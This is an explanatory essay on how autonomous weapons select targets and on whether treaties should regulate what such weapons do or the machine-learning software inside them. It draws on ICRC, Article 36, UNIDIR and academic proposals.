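# Behavioural versus technical regulation of autonomous weapons

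## How autonomous weapons choose targets, and what a rule can regulate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are old and simple. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, includes landmines, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle an area until their sensors find a target, then dive into it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon may use artificial intelligence but need not. The US Department of Defense defines the category in nearly the same way, as does a text on lethal systems that government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon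 Systems*, call this the standard view but think it is too broad for most purposes.

Governments have argued for more than a decade over new rules for autonomous weapons, including which weapons the rules should cover. A rule might apply because of what the weapon does, such as what it attacks, for how long, and whether a person has to approve the strike. Or it might apply because of the weapon's software, in particular because the software uses machine learning, which means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its decision rules by hand. These two criteria cover different weapons, for reasons that depend on how a weapon gets from activation to attack.

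### From activation to attack

With most weapons, a person chooses where and when to apply force. A gunner or bomber crew, for example, judges that something worth attacking is at a certain spot and directs force there. The user of an autonomous weapon instead specifies a kind of target, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors register a match. This contrast between applying force to a "where and when" and to a "what" comes from *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British non-profit Article 36.

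One example is a loitering munition designed to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew loads descriptions of the radars they want to hit and sets a search area. Launch is the activation, and from then until the munition explodes, nobody examines the signals it detects. In flight, a receiver measures properties of incoming radio signals, such as their frequency and pulse spacing. Software compares each measurement with the stored descriptions, and a signal that fits one of them is a match. If several signals match, the software picks one by some order of priority, which completes the selection. In the engagement, or attack, the munition dives at the signal's source and explodes.

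The stored description is called the target profile, and it is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. Article 36 lists weight for many landmines, heat-shape for certain anti-armour munitions, acoustic signature for some torpedoes and radar signature for some missile defences. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when anything presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine explodes above 150 kg. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but most children and most goats also weigh more than 10 kg and can set it off.

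A profile only approximates what its user intends to hit, and how much the gap matters depends on where the weapon operates. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. In a desert that is empty except for one armoured column, the profile matches almost only the vehicles the user intends to hit. On a road that also carries civilian traffic, each additional car or lorry lowers the chance that the weapon hits a military vehicle. A tighter profile would spare some of the cars, but it would also miss tanks whose heat differs slightly from the stored pattern.

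The ICRC's definition covers weapons that autonomously select a target and apply force to it. It excludes weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target already chosen, as well as computer tools that only advise a human decision-maker.

### Where people can set limits, approve or stop

People can shape an attack at several points along this chain. Designers decide what a target profile can specify and how narrow it is. The commander who activates the weapon chooses the area, the duration and the types of target, and can keep the weapon away from places where civilians live. After activation, an operator may have to approve each attack, or may only be able to stop one.

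Under the definition, a weapon is autonomous if it will fire unless a person vetoes the attack, but not if it must wait for approval, because a person then intervenes between selection and attack. The US definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Specialists often call a human who approves attacks "in the loop" and one who supervises "on the loop", but usage varies. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes automatic sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as "out of the loop", because once activated they select and engage targets on their own, even though someone can switch a sentry gun off. The entry adds that people may be able to oversee such weapons, but that they monitor and react far less well than the machine does.

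Militaries currently use autonomous weapons within fairly tight limits. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene, many of them stay fixed in one place, and militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars or warships where no civilians are present. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that militaries are moving toward mobile weapons, such as loitering munitions, and toward attacking more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

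A rule that requires human approval can also leave people with only a small part of the work. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, an online teaching unit on arms control, describes a simulated attack that the US Air Force's chief of staff presented in 2019. A satellite detected an enemy ship, and machines relayed its position to surveillance aircraft and command posts. The only human decision came at the end, when a destroyer had to fire the missile.

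A 2018 guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not state the organisation's policy, argued that work done before a weapon is activated counts as human control, because people write the software and running it carries out a human decision. On this view, choosing between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one means choosing between a process that people encoded earlier and a decision that someone makes live. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a site for military professionals, holds that input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control in use. The blog post is right that no machine takes over from people in any deep sense, but a programmer cannot know what will be on a particular road on a particular afternoon, and in the engine-heat example that is the knowledge that matters. The post also accepts that some attacks will need a good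 deal of direct human involvement. Much of the diplomatic debate uses the term "meaningful human control" for the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force to make the decision theirs.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

Sensor data can be compared with a target profile in two different ways. For the radar-hunting munition, an engineer can write the matching rule by hand, so that a signal counts as a target if its frequency and pulse spacing each fall within a set range. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this as "if this, do that" logic. Anyone who can read the rule can tell which signals will satisfy it, but not what else emits such signals. A readable rule can also be a terrible one, as the mine's very short rule is.

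Writing a rule of this sort for camera images is close to hopeless, because nobody can spell out in terms of pixels what every tank looks like from every angle. Engineers train a neural network instead, which is a large mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image enters as a list of pixel values, *x*, and the network computes a score *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for all the parameters together. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1. The weapon treats the image as a match when

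*f*(*x*, *θ*) ≥ *t*

for some threshold *t* that a person has set. A lower threshold catches more of the real tanks and also more tractors.

In supervised learning, people label a large collection of images ("tank", "lorry", "bus"), and a training program, not a programmer, adjusts the parameters *θ* step by step until the scores agree better with the labels. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that developers commonly split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A high score on the test images is evidence of how well the system handles images from the same collection, but the weapon may later meet a different landscape, different weather or an enemy who uses camouflage. Engineers call such a difference between training or test conditions and conditions of use "distribution shift".

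The target profile of this weapon is, in effect, the set of all images that score above *t*, which nobody can list or describe. Article 36 notes that it may be impossible to find out which features of an object trigger recognition, and that the things that trigger it wrongly may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. A commander can understand the mine's profile by reading it, but has to rely on tests to understand the network's.

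UNIDIR distinguishes a network that its makers "freeze" before deployment, once it performs well enough, from one that keeps updating its parameters from new data in the field, which is learning after deployment. Freezing fixes *θ*, so the military uses the same network it tested, although that network may still meet scenes unlike anything in its training data. Learning after deployment changes *θ*, and the profile changes with it. UNIDIR observes that such a weapon is soon a different system from the one its owners verified. Article 36 adds that a commander's legal judgement before launch would then concern conditions for attack that no longer hold, and Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly could not pass the testing that lawful fielding requires. These objections are strong, but they do not apply to frozen networks, and people who warn about "AI weapons" do not always say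 which kind they mean.

### Behavioural and technical rules

A behavioural rule applies to a weapon because of what it does, what effects it has, or how people control it, regardless of the software it runs. A technical rule applies because of how the software works, such as whether it uses neural networks or can learn after deployment.

A "behavioural" rule can regulate the conduct of the machine or of the people around it. A rule on the machine might forbid attacks on people, or limit how long a weapon may search and over what area. A rule on people might require an operator to supervise the weapon, be able to switch it off, or know what falls within its target profile. UNIDIR, sorting the definitions then in use, called these the "task/functions" and "human-centred" approaches and distinguished both from a "technology-centric" one. Meeting one kind of rule does not ensure that the other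 is met. A weapon may stay within every limit on area and target type while its operator understands nothing about it, or hit the wrong things despite an attentive operator.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful model of a technical rule. It proposes special oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and the machine learning must bring risks peculiar to AI, such as poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, "with or without human oversight". The paper calls these criteria "behavior-based", which is confusing because a weapon without machine learning can never meet them, however it behaves.

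Four imaginary weapons make the difference easier to see.

- Weapon A is a loitering munition that homes on radar signals by hand-written rules and attacks on its own. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a real weapon of roughly this type.
- Weapon B is a loitering munition that recognises vehicles in camera images with a neural network, frozen before deployment, and attacks on its own.
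- Weapon C carries the same network as B, but an operator must confirm each attack.
- Weapon D is a remotely piloted drone without machine learning. Its pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and fires.

| Weapon | What picks out the target | Who or what starts the attack | Rule on autonomous function | Rule on machine learning in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hand-written radar profile | The weapon | Covered | Not covered |
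| B | Neural network | The weapon | Covered | Covered |
| C | Neural network | An operator | Not covered | Covered |
| D | A pilot | A pilot | Not covered | Not covered |

Only B falls under both rules, so choosing between them largely means deciding whether it is worse to leave out A, an old-fashioned weapon that attacks unsupervised, or C, a modern one whose operator sees a box drawn around a vehicle and has a few seconds to press a button.

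B and C may even be the same object. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition can switch between a mode in which a human authorises attacks and one in which the AI carries them out. A rule on autonomous function would apply to that munition only in the second mode, while a rule on machine learning would apply in both. UNIDIR noted in 2017 that several machines, none of which can both select and attack targets alone, may do both when linked together, so a rule applied to each machine separately would not cover them.

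The table's fourth column shows only half of what a behavioural rule can do. A rule on human control could also cover C, for instance by requiring that the operator have enough time and information to refuse a bad recommendation. It would apply to D as well, though the pilot would usually satisfy it without trying. Some proposals fit neither column neatly. Article 36 suggests banning systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. The wording describes what the weapon does, but in practice the ban would mainly restrict learning after deployment.

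### The law of war and the talks in Geneva

Any new rule would add to law that already applies to all four weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires anyone planning or carrying out an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. It also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. These duties fall on people. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, the ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is easier for warships, which are military by nature, than for a lorry that becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol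 I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states party to it to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of each new weapon before they field it.

The main forum for negotiating new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a short framework treaty to which states attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Earlier protocols cover incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. UNIDIR remarked that the CCW had traditionally approached weapons through technical specifications such as range and payload, and that much of the bargaining was over what to include. In November 2026 a conference of the treaty's members ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on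 autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

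## The case for regulating function and human control

Most states and organisations that want a new treaty want behavioural rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 that would start negotiating from the text drafted in Geneva (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the November conference, warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". Treaty supporters' position is more moderate than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) describes the aim as "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to stop the use of the most unacceptable ones.

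### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC has worked out the most detailed scheme. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It builds on IHL's existing prohibition of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target. The ICRC argues that using a weapon when the user cannot tell what it will strike is "tantamount to blind firing".

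The other ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected from attack, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A profile written before launch cannot reflect these changes. The ICRC adds that armed groups and criminals might obtain such weapons, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

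There is also a moral argument for this ban. Article 36 objects that a weapon with a profile of people kills them merely as "producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics", and it applies this objection to soldiers as well as civilians. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president also called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, and sees such a weapon as no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The ban would also not protect a tank's crew from a weapon that recognises their tank. Article 36 accepts this and says that arguing against profiles of people is different from arguing against all harm to people. For now the practical argument is easier to defend, because a tank remains a military object while a soldier with raised hands is no longer a lawful target.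 If machines learned to recognise surrender reliably, that would weaken the practical argument but not the moral one.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits of four kinds:

- **Targets.** Users could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus that carried troops this morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon finds it.
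- **Scale.** The treaty would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many strikes it makes.
- **Situation.** Users could activate the weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision.** A person would have to be able to monitor the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time. A weapon that does not allow this would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

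The limit on situations is the most demanding. Read literally, it would confine autonomous weapons to places such as the open sea, empty desert and evacuated stretches of a front line, and keep them out of almost every inhabited town. The ICRC acknowledges that some of its proposals go beyond existing law. In August 2026 it complained that the Geneva draft did not ban targeting people and no longer included a clause restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

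### From the duties of commanders to limits on weapons

The legal argument for these limits is about people's decisions, and it does not mention software at any step.

Because IHL's duties fall on people, the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every possible strike before activating it. Nobody can do that for an unlimited range of strikes. It is feasible only if the weapon attacks few kinds of object, in a known area, for a short time, while little else changes. The ICRC bases its proposed limits on these conditions, and it describes the underlying law as "technology neutral".

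The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose a weapon attacks so fast that nobody can stop it when a school bus appears. In the ICRC's view, the weapon's speed does not excuse the commander. The law may have required the commander to use a slower weapon that let a person intervene, if doing so was feasible and would have reduced the harm to civilians.

The steps are sound, but they set no maximum area or duration. Those limits depend partly on what counts as "an attack". The ICRC treats each occasion on which a weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, beginning at activation, but concedes that views on this differ. A state could regard a day-long mission by fifty munitions as a single attack and assess it once. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 considers this one of the main dangers of autonomy. As the idea of an attack expands from a local action to a whole operation, a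 single human judgement covers more violence, and each possible strike gets less thought.

Article 36 also accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, and that existing law does not straightforwardly impose very narrow limits. This makes it harder to present the proposals as restatements of the law. It also gives states a reason to negotiate, because those that agree on the general duties may disagree about what those duties permit.

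### Why the rules leave out the software

Supporters give three practical reasons for attaching rules to function and control.

Software methods change faster than treaties. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, recommends building international limits from three kinds of control: on the weapon's settings, on the environment where it operates, and on how people supervise it. Boulanin and colleagues favour these because none is tied to a specific technology, so they should still make sense for weapons not yet invented. For example, a limit of thirty minutes over ten square kilometres can apply unchanged whatever software the weapon runs.

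A functional rule is also hard to escape by changing the algorithm. If a treaty restricted only neural networks, a manufacturer could switch to another statistical method, or a very long list of hand-written rules, and sell a weapon that hits the same objects and makes many of the same mistakes. A functional rule would still cover the new weapon because it selects and attacks targets by itself. Article 36 points out that a definition based on the process also covers systems whose sensors, computers and explosives are on different machines. But a manufacturer can escape a functional rule by changing the function, for instance by adding a button for an operator to press.

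Finally, people without technical training can apply many of these rules. A diplomat can negotiate a time limit, a judge can ask whether a commander exceeded it, and a soldier can be trained to observe it. Article 36 would not expect a commander to know the sensor values that trigger a weapon, only what they mean in practice, for example that the weapon will also attack delivery vans. Someone with technical knowledge still has to discover this and tell the commander, so the rules reduce but do not eliminate the need for specialists.

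### Meaningful human control

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and has promoted it since 2013. Its first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Its second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. Article 36 concludes that some human control is necessary and that it must have some substance.

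The 2016 paper lists four elements of that substance:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the place where it will operate;
- human judgement and action at the right time, with some chance to intervene later;
- a framework of accountability that includes the commander and also the people who produce and maintain the weapon.

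A weapon's range and endurance affect human control even if it never malfunctions. A commander may know what is on a road now, but knows less about the next valley, and even less about what will be in either place in six hours. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer mission always means less control. Because surroundings differ in complexity, a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

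Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments decided what the word required, and that the phrase was meant to start that discussion. It did so with some success. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that states negotiate a treaty to ensure meaningful human control, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve it. The vagueness helped governments with different aims use the same words. But a treaty that contained little more than the phrase would settle almost nothing, because every government could declare its own procedures meaningful.

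Some campaigners worry that negotiators will define human control too narrowly. Stop Killer Robots warns that the Geneva talks have come to focus on compliance with international law, and that the broader importance of human control may be overlooked. On this view, a strike could satisfy every rule of international humanitarian law and still be wrong because nobody really decided on it.

### Rules about target profiles

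In its 2019 paper, Article 36 tried to turn the general demand for human control into rules precise enough to debate. Every autonomous weapon needs a target profile, so lawmakers have something definite to regulate.

Besides bans on profiles of people and on profiles that can change during use, the paper suggests a duty for users to understand the profile, including which unintended objects match it. Testers of the weapon that homes on engine heat would have to find out what else sets it off, not just test it on armoured vehicles and tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles. Unintended matches can be hard to guess even when the profile is easy to understand. Article 36 refers to research from 2001 by sports scientists at Loughborough University, who found that a skipping child can easily press down with more than the 150 kg that sets off a common type of anti-vehicle mine.

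If a profile matches both civilian and military objects, Article 36 would forbid using the weapon where the two are mixed, or require the user to keep civilians out, for example with fences and guards. It warns that the second option can make civilians responsible for staying away, and that fences can fall down and guards can flee.

Article 36 also proposes a rule on safety features, such as a munition's ability to hold its fire when its camera detects a red cross on an ambulance. Users would have to judge the risk to civilians as if the feature did not exist. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas this munition would spare only those with a mark it can recognise, and many ambulances are improvised or covered in mud. Commanders might also trust the feature and attack in places they would otherwise have avoided. Militaries could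 still install it as extra protection, but they would get no legal credit for a feature that worked, and so would have less reason to pay for one.

Other duties would require commanders to control the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the scale of each explosion. A little arithmetic shows why the number of strikes matters. Suppose that each strike has a probability *p* of hitting the wrong object, and that errors are independent. The probability of at least one wrong hit in *n* strikes is

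1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2 per cent and errors are independent, the risk of at least one error in twenty strikes is about 33 per cent. Real errors may not be independent. Twenty munitions with the same neural network might all misclassify the same kind of tractor as a tank, so that most missions go well and a few go very badly.

Article 36 does not put numbers on most of these limits because weapons and surroundings vary so much. It ends with questions for governments that consider existing law sufficient, such as whether they would accept a weapon whose commander does not know what besides the intended targets fits its target profile. The questions are well chosen because two governments can both say that the law is clear and still answer them differently.

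### Control that varies with the weapon

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for one standard of human control for all weapons. A standard strict enough for a drone over a city would outlaw missile defences that few people object to, and loosening it to allow those defences would let drones operate over cities with far too little human control.

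They begin with the purposes of control. A person should be there to prevent disasters when the weapon errs, to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They then distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
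3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make level 1 or 2 the default but would let states agree on exceptions. They call these exceptions "bridge rules" because they connect general principles to particular weapons, and each is an if-then statement. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, then level 4 is enough. Level 3 might be enough for targets that planners have already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, because the operator could still check whether anyone was wounded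 or surrendering.

They reject level 5 unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice is really the user's. A salvo fired at one line of tanks can qualify, even if the missiles decide among themselves which tank each will hit. They are much more doubtful about the autonomous mode of Britain's Brimstone missile, in which the missile searches a box on the map for targets. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

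The ICRC's scheme also varies with the weapon, but it has a different default for weapons that nobody has foreseen. States may use them within the ICRC's limits unless one of the bans applies, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the targets until states agree otherwise. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default gives civilians more protection and requires more of governments, especially in a forum where one state can block agreement. Militaries that want an exception would have to persuade their rivals, and would probably prefer not to join the treaty.

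Their scheme is also partly technical. The "if" part of a bridge rule can include how the weapon works, and they list learned decision-making, along with loitering and swarming, as a reason to require more control. A rule can therefore depend mainly on function and still account for machine learning.

### The objection that the definition is too broad

Lundgren and Wood object that the functional definition, read literally, covers not only landmines and missile interceptors but also combat dogs, the bats that American researchers considered using to carry incendiary bombs in the Second World War, human soldiers, and chatbots that pick out foreign internet users and send them propaganda.

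The odder examples are easy to exclude. Lundgren and Wood themselves exclude dogs and soldiers by adding the words "machine-based". The chatbot fits the US definition only because "engage" can mean sending someone a message. The ICRC specifies that engaging a target means applying force to it.

The serious objection to the broad definition is that it covers both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts people. Supporters can reply that a weapon need not be banned just because the definition covers it. The definition determines which weapons must meet conditions, and the rules then set different conditions for different weapons. A ship's missile interceptor attacks objects that are military by nature, usually far from civilians and under an operator's supervision, so it would pass the ICRC's tests with little or no change. An anti-personnel mine would fail them because people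 set it off.

Lundgren and Wood come close to accepting this reply. They accept that a broad definition may suit fundamental norms, and they propose a base definition to which lawyers or engineers can add modules, for example on the level of autonomy, on mobility, or on whether the weapon attacks people or objects. The ICRC draws several of the same distinctions, but puts them in the duties instead of the definition. The ICRC's arrangement has an advantage for a treaty, because a weapon outside the definition is subject to no duties, while a weapon inside it is subject to at least the lightest ones.

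A narrow definition can help governments keep existing weapons out of the discussion. In 2017 the UK's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood observe that the definition seems designed to allow that statement. The ministry has since softened it. France and Germany said in 2018 that the talks concerned only fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. In a statement that Article 36 quotes, Switzerland answered that year that a weapon could be "very simple and 'unintelligent' in its design, but highly autonomous" in what it does.

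A broad definition still makes a treaty politically harder to agree. Article 36 suspects that some states resist such a definition because they fear the treaty would cover weapons they already own. Assuring a government that most of those weapons would be subject to only light duties may not satisfy it if it has not yet seen the duties.

### Does the AI method return by another door?

The ICRC has proposed a ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Many neural networks have the same problem, so the ban could work as a technical rule even though it is written in behavioural language and does not mention neural networks.

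The answer depends on what people have to understand. In one place the ICRC applies the test to a weapon's "effects", and in another to its "functioning and effects". The difference matters for a frozen network like weapon B's. If trials in many landscapes show how often B mistakes tractors for tanks, and it will operate only in similar landscapes, a commander could predict its effects fairly well, much as a gunner knows how widely shells scatter but not where each will land. If the commander also has to explain the network's functioning, including which features of an image made it choose one vehicle over another, B may fail the ICRC's test however well it performs in trials.

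The ICRC's reasoning tends to support the stricter reading. It says that an opaque system may prevent people from directing the weapon at a specific military objective, which would make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. It is most worried about machine learning that changes how the weapon functions after activation, but its concern about opacity extends beyond that case. Article 36 says more directly that a duty to understand target profiles has implications for building them through machine learning.

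Even so, the ban would not be equivalent to a rule on machine learning. A small learned model might pass if an engineer can inspect it. A swarm of drones following short hand-written rules might fail, because the drones' interactions can produce behaviour that nobody can predict from the rules. The AI method would be evidence about whether a weapon meets the standard, but the same standard would apply to all software.

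Requiring neural networks to be "sufficiently explainable" weakens two of the practical arguments for behavioural rules. A soldier can check a time limit but cannot check whether a network is sufficiently explainable, and whether a given weapon complies may change as methods of testing and explaining networks improve. The word "sufficiently" also leaves the main decision to whoever applies the rule. A cautious state could reject every neural network in targeting, while a bolder one could approve any network that did well in tests. Negotiators who want either result will have to specify it in the rule.

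### The four example weapons

The table applies the ICRC's proposals and Amoroso and Tamburrini's default to the four weapons.

| Weapon | The two bans | The limits on use | Default that a person chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: radar-hunting munition, hand-written rules | Probably passes both | Apply | Not met |
| B: vehicle-hunting munition, frozen network | Depends on the meaning of "sufficiently" | Apply | Not met |
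| C: same network, operator confirms | Do not apply | Do not apply | Not quite met |
| D: remotely piloted drone | Do not apply | Do not apply | Met |

Weapon A shows why it is useful for these rules to apply regardless of a weapon's software. Its target profile is readable and a military radar is a military object by nature, so neither ban is likely to stop it. But a newer version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, and in that time an enemy can park a mobile radar beside a hospital. The munition would correctly recognise the radar and dive at it. Limits on how long and over what area the munition can operate, and a way to call it off, address this danger directly.

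Weapon B would face the same limits. If its network recognises only tanks, its user could send it against an armoured column in empty country. If it also attacks lorries, it breaks the limit on targets, because few lorries are military by nature. If its makers retrained it to recognise soldiers, the ban on targeting people would apply, however accurate the weapon was.

The ICRC's definition excludes weapon C, the hard case, so a manufacturer could take weapon B out of the treaty's reach by adding a confirm button. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put C at level 3, one step short of their default, and would require either an agreed exception or a redesign that lets the operator choose among several targets. Article 36's premise about the "fire" button fits C even better, because C's operator may add very little judgement. If states adopted the ICRC's two bans and its limits on use without any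 duties for non-autonomous weapons, only existing law would govern C.

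## The case for regulating the AI methods inside the weapon

Weapon C is the best argument for technical rules, because its network makes the same mistakes as weapon B's and its operator may approve many of them. If the network is the source of the danger, a rule should apply wherever a military uses a network to choose targets, whether a person or the weapon itself decides to fire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, from Harvard and the US Army War College, argue for such a rule.

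### Why learned software might need its own rules

If weapon A attacks the wrong transmitter, an engineer can usually trace the mistake to a particular line of its matching rule, but nobody can do that with a large neural network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a network's performance can drop sharply when its inputs differ from the training data in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Performance can also decline over time, even if the network is frozen, because an enemy can change how its equipment looks, for example by repainting its lorries.

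Testing can make the problem worse. Suppose developers train a weapon on images from many parts of the world but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting the model after each trial. The model gradually becomes specialised for European terrain, and may get worse in the tropics even though its original training data included tropical scenes. Because the trial results keep improving, the developers see no sign of any decline elsewhere.

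Behavioural rules depend on tests too. For weapon B, a duty to know what falls within the target profile means little until someone decides which landscapes to test, how many errors are too many, and when to repeat the tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "meaningful human control" leaves such questions open, as does "appropriate human judgment", the phrase the US military prefers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for a review after updates to a model but does not define a "substantial" update. On this view, technical standards would keep the general principles and "make them testable and enforceable".

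The argument is that Weapon B's mistakes are harder to foresee than an older weapon's, so a safety check designed for readable software would miss them. This can be true even if weapons with machine learning are no more dangerous than older ones. B may well avoid buses that a munition homing on engine heat would hit. The argument seems right for large networks, but it is less convincing for a small learned model that an engineer can inspect, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches.

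### Two criteria and a call for better tests

The two criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues cover military systems that need machine learning to function and use it to make decisions or give advice on lethal force. Their examples go beyond weapons such as the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, to software that supports command and targeting, such as the American Project Maven and Israel's Lavender. A rule limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would cover neither Maven nor Lavender.

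Although the first criterion names a method, the paper calls both criteria "behavior-based" because regulators would look at how a system works instead of at labels such as "fully autonomous". The AI method determines which systems must be tested, but the requirement itself is about behaviour. Those systems would have to perform well in the tests, and the stated goal is "not to constrain architectures".

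The case for extra oversight rests on five risks. Two concern how weapons perform: failures that go unnoticed in use, such as a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert, and opaque decisions that an operator cannot override in time. The third is that widespread access to AI weapons will feed arms races and make escalation more likely. The last two concern AI research: governments may restrict publication and international collaboration, and military programmes may absorb university scientists without clearly telling them. These two risks would remain even if every weapon passed its tests. They are good reasons for AI researchers to care about military policy, but weak reasons to regulate munitions separately because they contain a neural network.

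The paper's five recommendations are just as varied:

- Ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly limit its use for advice on nuclear strategy.
- Develop international standards for testing military AI.
- Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- Clarify when civilian AI models, data centres and researchers become lawful targets because a military uses their work.
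- Have universities and companies publish rules that keep civilian research separate from military work, and disclose military funding.

Naming the technology has a drawback, as the nuclear ban shows. A ban on machine learning would not cover a hand-written program that launched missiles whenever certain sensors tripped, though such a program would be at least as alarming.

The testing standards make the most use of the two criteria. They would include stress tests, minimum performance when surroundings change, and monitoring after deployment. States would agree on them in a voluntary consortium that kept revising them, much as engineers revise internet protocols, and each government would test its own weapons with its own staff. This arrangement could keep up with the technology and protect military secrets, but it would also let a government help write the standards and then judge its own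 weapons leniently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but do not explain how it would do so when governments run the tests themselves.

### Trigger, ban or design duty

A technical rule can require scrutiny of weapons that use a particular AI method, as this proposal does. It can also ban a method outright, or set requirements for how makers build and document their software. An objection to one of these kinds of rule often does not apply to the other two.

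The main candidate for a ban is learning after deployment, because a weapons review cannot settle whether a weapon is legal if the weapon will later change itself. Lundgren and Wood add that such a weapon may be too unpredictable for anyone to direct at a specific military target, and Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed in this way. They conclude that such weapons are probably illegal already and "worth pre-emptively banning". The text that experts drafted in Geneva in 2026 includes a clause on real-time learning.

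A ban on any software that updates its own parameters would be difficult to word. Read literally, it would cover the filters that guided missiles have long used to re-estimate quantities such as sensor error during flight. Engineers understand these filters well, and the filters do not affect what the missile treats as a target. A sensible ban would therefore have to specify which parameters must stay fixed, and the obvious choice is those that determine the target profile.

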